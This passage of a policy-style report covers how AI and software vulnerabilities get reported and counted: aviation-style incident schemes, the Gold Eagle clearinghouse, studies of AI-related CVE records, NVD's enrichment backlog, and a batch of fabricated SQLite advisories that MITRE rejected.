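Suppliers get much weaker immunity than pilots, who can avoid a suspension by reporting. Under the act, "the mere act of notification" does not increase a supplier's liability, but the supplier can still face a penalty for the poor security that the report reveals.

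The collector is also closer to the regulator. ENISA doesn't fine suppliers, but the national response teams must give market surveillance authorities, which enforce the act, the information they need from reports about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. This is reasonable for a compulsory system, since regulators can't act on reports they don't see, but it is a poor way to persuade a company to admit a near miss.

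Two other differences between aviation and AI would remain even with better rules. Pilots report as individuals, while an AI company's report usually passes through lawyers who worry about lawsuits and competitors. An engineer who wanted to report alone would need protection from their employer as well as the regulator. Removing names also works better in a large profession. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a description of the model may identify the company. Anonymity is more realistic for the thousands of companies that build products on those models, so they would be a better place to start an aviation-style system for AI.

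### Collections of AI incidents and plans for sharing them

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020 and was modeled partly on aviation incident reporting, avoids these problems by relying mainly on press reports and other public accounts. It doesn't need to offer immunity because the incidents are already public. For the same reason, it contains few attacks that companies have kept quiet. Several other schemes try to collect those as well.

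| Scheme | What it offers | Protection for the person reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, October 2024 | A form for attacks on AI systems and failures of them; contributors receive others' reports | MITRE removes identifying details and is not a regulator | Open to reports |
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Checklists of what to tell CISA about an incident or vulnerability | TLP labels and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Published, but CISA has fewer partnerships to use it in |
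| AI-ISAC, proposed July 2025 | Warnings about threats to AI across critical industries | Undecided in the plan | Proposed; no confirmed opening date |
| OECD common framework, February 2025 | A common format for incident records, with 7 compulsory fields | None; it is a format, not a place to send reports | Available to governments and database operators |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, especially those that AI finds | Unspecified at launch | Operating |

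MITRE's scheme is the closest to the aviation model. It offers anonymity, its collector can't punish anyone, and members have a reason to contribute because they receive information in return. But it can't grant immunity, and a company that never joins misses out only on the shared reports. Its form is also the longest that Longpre and colleagues compared, though FLARE-AI could reduce the work of filling it in.

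CISA's playbook lists which details would help in a report and describes how CISA may share them, but it does not require companies to report. The playbook's legal protection has been unreliable, because the 2015 law behind it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. Security executive Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA has also lost staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure companies. CISA may therefore have fewer people to act on the reports it receives.

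The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the AI-ISAC and gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of setting it up. Cybersecurity Dive's August 2026 account of new coordination projects doesn't mention the AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs could do much of the same work for their own industries, but when banks, hospitals and retailers all use the same model, there is a good argument for a centre that covers them all.

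The OECD's framework would be most useful for comparing countries. It leaves out the technical details of an attack, but a government could attach a CVE or ATLAS reference to each record so that readers could look them up.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, is the largest of the new American schemes. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. The order put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the clearinghouse was already operating when the White House announced it.

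Companies and open-source projects take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. Reports arrive through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, where software is supposed to remove duplicates and rank the rest. CERT/CC's staff then decide which reports need coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

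The idea has some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard thinks the government is well placed to tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. It knows more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting. A maintainer with 50 reports could use that information to decide which flaws to fix first.

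Both also doubt parts of the plan. The order asks the clearinghouse to stop different groups from scanning the same software, but Moussouris points out that this can work only for those who take part. Lorenc thinks the worry about false reports is a little out of date, because organisations have become better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He also expects most finders to keep reporting to the supplier first and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination.

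Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris says that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that submissions could wait for weeks or months as a result. AI can sort reports quickly, but a person still has to persuade a supplier that hasn't replied to do so. Gold Eagle was meant to reduce delays, but without more staff it could make them worse.

Critics also question putting the Treasury in charge. Stamos argues that Congress had already given this work to CISA and that the government should rebuild that agency instead. Moussouris says the Treasury lacks the experience and the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA built over decades. The Treasury does know the banks, some of which were early users of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding vulnerabilities, but that does little to help volunteers who maintain Python libraries.

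The objection to governments holding unpatched vulnerabilities applies more strongly to Gold Eagle than to the European platform. A useful report to Gold Eagle needs enough detail for someone to check it and write a fix, and it may describe a flaw that no attacker has found. Moussouris calls such a collection "a juicy target", since an attacker could break in once instead of attacking more than a thousand projects separately. The National Security Agency's role adds to the concern, because the agency gathers intelligence as well as defending networks. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

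Staged reporting would reduce the danger, because a thief would get much less from the clearinghouse. A finder could first submit the name of the product and the type of weakness, and send the working details only to the supplier and the CERT/CC analyst on the case. The clearinghouse could delete those details once a fix was out. Staged reporting would, however, make it somewhat harder for the clearinghouse to spot duplicates.

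Gold Eagle also has rival coordination projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, and Chainguard's Athena. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a legal alert from September, adds initiatives by American states. A finder could report one flaw to five places, each of which assumes that another is handling it. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on who hears about a flaw and in what order, and they would need to do so before an urgent case arrives.

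GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. The aviation system gained that trust by moving reports away from the regulator and giving pilots something in return. So far, Gold Eagle offers companies little that they can't get by writing directly to the supplier or CERT/CC. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now so it can later tell whether the clearinghouse has helped. The most useful measure would be the time from a report to an installed fix, compared with the time for similar flaws that never went through Gold Eagle.

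## Checking that the public record is complete and accurate

Reports to governments and sharing groups mostly stay confidential, so anyone else who wants to know how often AI components fail has to rely on public databases. Some flaws are missing from these databases, and some records describe flaws that don't exist. Both errors have become harder to catch because the number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026.

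### How much of CVE concerns AI

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (AISec workshop, 2025), Maugeri sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into AI and non-AI groups.

| Group | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in AI software | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks on how models learn or respond | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

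The PyTorch loading flaw would belong in the first group. An example of the second is CVE-2024-3303, which, according to GCVE, let an attacker use prompt injection to read private discussions on GitLab, a platform for software developers. Maugeri uses "supply chain" more narrowly than usual, since poisoned training data would count as adversarial AI.

Maugeri classified the records with an actor-critic system of AI agents, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. The critic can catch careless mistakes, but both agents work from the same short description. If the description mentions only a web form that doesn't check its input, neither agent can tell that the form belongs to a tool for training models. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full advisories and the related weakness entries.

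False alarms are a serious problem when the thing counted is rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 128,000 records concern AI, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would label 1,800 records correctly as AI and 630 incorrectly, so about a quarter of its "AI" records would be wrong. To measure both false alarms and missed records, people would have to check a random sample from every group, including the records the classifier called non-AI.

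Finer categories are probably less reliable. Maugeri also sorted the adversarial records into NIST's attack categories and found some categories underrepresented. This could mean that few people report such attacks, that the attacks rarely qualify for a CVE identifier, or that the classifier put them elsewhere. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research that found a similar difficulty, with language models better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry.

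Other counts differ widely. Cisco Talos searched for keywords such as "PyTorch" and "prompt injection". Zafran, a security vendor, estimated how many records described vulnerabilities in AI frameworks, programs that run models, and tools with AI built in. The table compares their figures for 2025 with the count by Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI.

| Count | AI-related CVE records in 2025 | Share of that year's records |
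|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | 330 | 0.7% |
| Zafran | 1,418 | 2.9% |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2,130 | 4.4% |

Girnus and colleagues found more AI-related records in one year than Maugeri found in five, so they must be using a much broader definition, a more sensitive method or both. The Cisco Talos count nearly doubled from 168 in 2024, while the TrendAI count rose by about a third. Both grew faster than CVE as a whole. *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), puts CVE's growth at around 20%. AI's share of CVE therefore probably rose in 2025, although nobody can say with confidence what that share is.

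### Flaws in software for language models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked beyond CVE in *SoK*. They started with 567 popular GitHub projects related to language models and gathered more than 4,000 vulnerability reports from databases, security companies and huntr, a website that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing old, irrelevant and duplicate reports, they read the remaining 597 by hand and coded the vulnerabilities with a kappa above 0.8. They kept 529, from 75 projects, dated from January 2023 to October 2024.

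About half of the flaws (50.3%) were in the application layer, which includes chatbot interfaces and the code that connects a model to other services. Another 42.7% were in the "model layer", which consists of the software for training, compressing and running models, not the models themselves. The most common cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. A further 25.1% came from failing to make input or output safe before using it.

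Fixes were available for 300 of the 529 flaws (57%), but 8% of those fixes were ineffective, leading to 34 recurring vulnerabilities. An entry marked "fixed" in a public database can therefore be wrong, as vLLM's users discovered when the PyTorch flaw undid an earlier fix.

The sample depends heavily on where people looked. Two-thirds of the 597 candidates (397) came from huntr, so the results partly reflect which projects huntr paid people to examine. Only 51 came from MITRE's CVE list, but the rest weren't necessarily missing from it, because Wang and colleagues had removed 310 MITRE records as duplicates of reports they already held. They also included only projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. This leaves out small tools that nobody has examined closely.

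### What developers tell each other

Developers often discuss a problem in public before anyone files a formal report. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Only about 1% contained a security term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". They trained a small language model to recognise other security discussions, which brought the total number of security posts to 312,868, or 14%.

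The researchers tested the classifier on 100 randomly chosen posts without security keywords, 18 of which concerned security. It scored 0.79 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but the test was very small. If a classifier found 15 of 18 security posts, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 61% to 94%. The overall total is still plausible, because the 18% that people found by hand isn't far from 14%.

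The researchers then read 753 posts and identified 32 types of security issue and 24 types of solution. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialization, the weakness behind the PyTorch flaw, were among the most common issues. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that security issues are growing far faster than formal CVE reporting. Comparing posts with CVEs needs care, because many posts can discuss the same vulnerability. One thread about the tampered Ultralytics releases attracted more than 150 interactions, and users of other projects opened their own threads about the same attack. The 312,868 posts could therefore describe far fewer flaws, and many of the posts ask questions or report accidents that would never qualify for a CVE identifier.

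| Study | What it examines | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | CVE records | Malicious packages, altered models and most flaws on a provider's own servers |
| Wang and colleagues | Reported flaws in popular open-source projects | Rented models, commercial products, small projects and poisoned data |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public posts by developers | Private reports, companies' internal discussions and projects with no link to Hugging Face |

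Of the PyTorch, Ultralytics and PoisonGPT cases, a researcher who relied on CVE alone would find only the first.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many vulnerabilities are missing from two databases:

estimated total = (number in the first × number in the second) / number in both

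Suppose one database has 400 flaws in AI libraries, another has 300, and 200 are in both. The estimated total is 600 (400 × 300 / 200). The two databases contain 500 different flaws between them, so about 100 are missing from both. The estimate is too low if the databases copy from each other, as many do, because copying increases the overlap. It also leaves out flaws that neither database would accept, such as a planted falsehood.

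Figures from VulnDB, a commercial database, suggest that CVE omits many vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, reports that VulnDB covers every CVE record and more than 116,000 vulnerabilities without a CVE identifier. For 2025, however, VulnDB listed 44,146 vulnerabilities, while CVE had 48,175 records, so Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 of that year's CVE records don't represent distinct flaws. Jericho wrote the piece for Flashpoint, which sells VulnDB, and outsiders can't easily check the figures without paying for access.

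CVE deliberately leaves out malicious packages. Mondoo, another security vendor, counted 192,742 of them in 2025, four times the number of CVE records, although most would never reach an AI developer.

### More records and fewer checks

| Period | New CVE records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,175 | Mondoo |
| January to April 2026 | 20,293 | Gamblin |
| April to June 2026 | 20,701 | AhnLab |
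| January to mid-September 2026 | More than 67,000 | Starks |
| January to 18 November 2026 | More than 100,000 | Abdullahi |

The Stack gives 48,185 for 2025, but the difference is too small to matter. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) gives the monthly figures for early 2026, AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure, and Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) gives the latest total. Between mid-September and mid-November, CVE grew by around 16,000 records a month, compared with 4,283 in January. In May, Gamblin forecast 65,632 records for the whole year, but CVE had passed that number by September.

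The number of records can rise without software becoming less safe. GitHub published 4,313 records in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own numbers. Many AI libraries are on GitHub, so the same work could make AI vulnerabilities seem to surge. This work explains much of the growth up to April, but Gamblin's data can't show what caused the much faster growth in the autumn.

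NVD could not keep pace with submissions even before then. Its analysts "enrich" records by adding severity scores, weakness types and the product names that scanners search for. In April 2026 NIST, which runs NVD, announced that submissions had increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Enriching the same number in 2026 would cover at most 42% of that year's first 100,000 records.

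Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists as:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day;
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses;
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", which includes software with special privileges or direct access to networks or computing resources.

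Other new records still appear in NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST also removed its backlog of records from before March 2026 from the schedule. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so if it has the resources.

It is hard to predict which AI libraries will qualify. vLLM seems to fit the definition of critical software because it accepts requests over a network and uses graphics chips directly, but a reading that broad would cover most server software and wouldn't help NIST set priorities. PyTorch may qualify because federal agencies probably use it, but a small MCP server that a volunteer published last month is much less likely to qualify on any ground. NIST will probably keep enriching records for the best-known AI software and stop enriching those for new tools that few people have examined.

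The loss is smaller for open-source packages than for commercial AI products, because OSV and GitHub already list affected Python packages by name and version. But the loss could still make AI vulnerabilities harder to count. Zafran found that only the records NVD had fully analysed were consistently classified as AI-related, so a fall in the number of AI records might only mean that NVD had analysed fewer records.

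NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 04/29/2026* (2026) shows that, in a sample of 40 GitHub records, NIST agreed with 249 of 320 answers to the CVSS questions, or 77.8%. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) gives 70.9% for VulDB, another CNA. NIST's answer wasn't always better. For one GitHub record, its analyst changed the attack vector from "local" to "network" because of a lack of information. Still, users could see from a disagreement that a score was doubtful, and they will now see fewer disagreements.

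CNAs can do more of the work themselves. By May 2026, the CVE Program recognised 261 of its more than 500 CNAs for adding this kind of data to their own records. Someone else may need to add it for the remaining half or so.

### The invented flaws in SQLite

In July 2026 a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database program that many other products include. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog compared six of the SQLite reports with the source code, built the official versions and ran the supplied tests. No test caused a crash. One report cited line 3,555 of a file that had 2,706 lines, and another blamed a function that SQLite's developers didn't write until two years after the supposedly faulty version.

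JFrog then checked all 55 advisories from the account and found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified. JFrog believes that an AI model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Language models do often invent functions and line numbers in this way, but such detectors make mistakes, so the evidence that an AI wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that the flaws are false.

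Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes all 55 as CVEs, but only some had reached the public CVE list. Those that did had passed through several organisations:

1. MITRE accepted the requests through a public form that doesn't verify the sender's identity and lets the sender propose a severity score.
2. NVD showed some of the flaws as critical, and CISA's added data agreed.
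3. Red Hat at first gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

None of these steps required anyone to reproduce the flaw. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other CNAs that handle other people's code work on "the honor system". They often lack the money, software or equipment to test a claim.

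Berger argues that NVD's analysts were a safety net until NIST cut back its analysis in February 2024. This probably gives the old system too much credit, because in NIST's own account analysts read public material and add scores and product names, but don't run the attack. An analyst might have noticed that SQLite's official list of vulnerabilities included none of these flaws, but one who missed this would have made the false records more convincing by adding neat product data.

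MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, within days of publication. False reports about SQLite are relatively easy to catch because it is famous, its source code is public and its developers keep their own list of genuine vulnerabilities. A false report about a little-known AI library could stay in the record much longer. If the retailer used an AI agent to repair its software, the agent might spend hours looking for a function that didn't exist, or change correct code to fix an imaginary flaw.

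The retailer can protect itself with fairly little effort by checking whether the supplier has confirmed the flaw and whether the record links to an actual code change. If the supplier hasn't confirmed it, the retailer has good reason to test the claim before acting on it, though the flaw may still be real, since some suppliers never reply.

### Who pays for CVE, and proposals to change it

MITRE runs the CVE programme with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, so the programme still depends on one government's budget, despite the funding scare of April 2025. After the scare, several CVE Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that could take over the programme and raise money from more sources. CISA has since said that the programme is fully funded, which makes a sudden shutdown less likely for now.

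Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that CISA set out a framework for more accurate CVE data in September 2026. Funding the programme doesn't by itself improve its records, because many errors start with CNAs and finders that CISA doesn't employ.

The CVE Program's forum on AI and vulnerability discovery took place on 30 July 2026, the day JFrog published its findings. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a survey during the event, participants strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload. Researchers tended to find automation helpful, while open-source maintainers reported little reduction in manual work. The survey covered only people who chose to attend, and its organisers called it a beta test.

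At the forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a system in development that screens reports before a maintainer has to read them by checking whether the files and functions they cite exist. This would have caught the reference to line 3,555. It wouldn't catch a more careful fake that cited real code, so CNAs would also need a working test for at least the most severe claims. Such a test would be harder to provide for a rented model.

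Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended package URLs for linking upstream flaws to downstream products. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE records to show how attackers can combine vulnerabilities. Both measures would help with AI agents, since an attacker may use prompt injection to reach an ordinary flaw in one of an agent's tools. Participants supported more work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

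In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise NVD. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management and called for structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. The authors are right to look beyond NVD. More analysts could reduce its backlog, but they would still enrich false records if nobody checked the claims at the start.

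### Whether more databases help

Europe has begun to build alternatives. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, with its own identifiers alongside CVE numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, started GCVE, a decentralised system in which each approved organisation gets its own number and can issue identifiers without asking a central body for each one.

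GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE records, so GCVE's database lists the GitLab flaw CVE-2024-3303 as GCVE-0-2024-3303. A program can convert one to the other by changing the prefix. Other GCVE identifiers have no obvious CVE counterpart. For instance, *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025) lists a flaw in HexStrike AI, an MCP server, as CVE-2025-35028 and links to a separate record whose identifier begins "GCVE-1337-2025". A scanner that didn't match the two identifiers would count the flaw twice.

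Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities are multiplying too. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* offers six side by side, including those of CISA, CIRCL and ENISA. Having several is useful because no agency sees every attack, but a company that promises to fix every known exploited vulnerability within a week now has to state which catalogue it means.

Having several databases protects well against the loss of any one of them. If CVE's funding failed, a European copy could keep existing records available and GCVE could continue to issue identifiers. Several databases also help fill gaps, as OSV does for malicious packages. They improve accuracy only if their staff check claims independently. The false SQLite records spread because organisations copied and scored the same unverified claim, and more copies would have made the claim look better supported without adding evidence.

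These benefits justify the extra identifiers if databases follow a few common rules. An organisation that finds an existing record should reuse its identifier, or at least list it as an alias. Each database should show which facts its maintainers checked and which they copied. It should also pass on corrections as quickly as new records. Otherwise, the retailer's scanner can keep using a copy of a CVE record that has been rejected.
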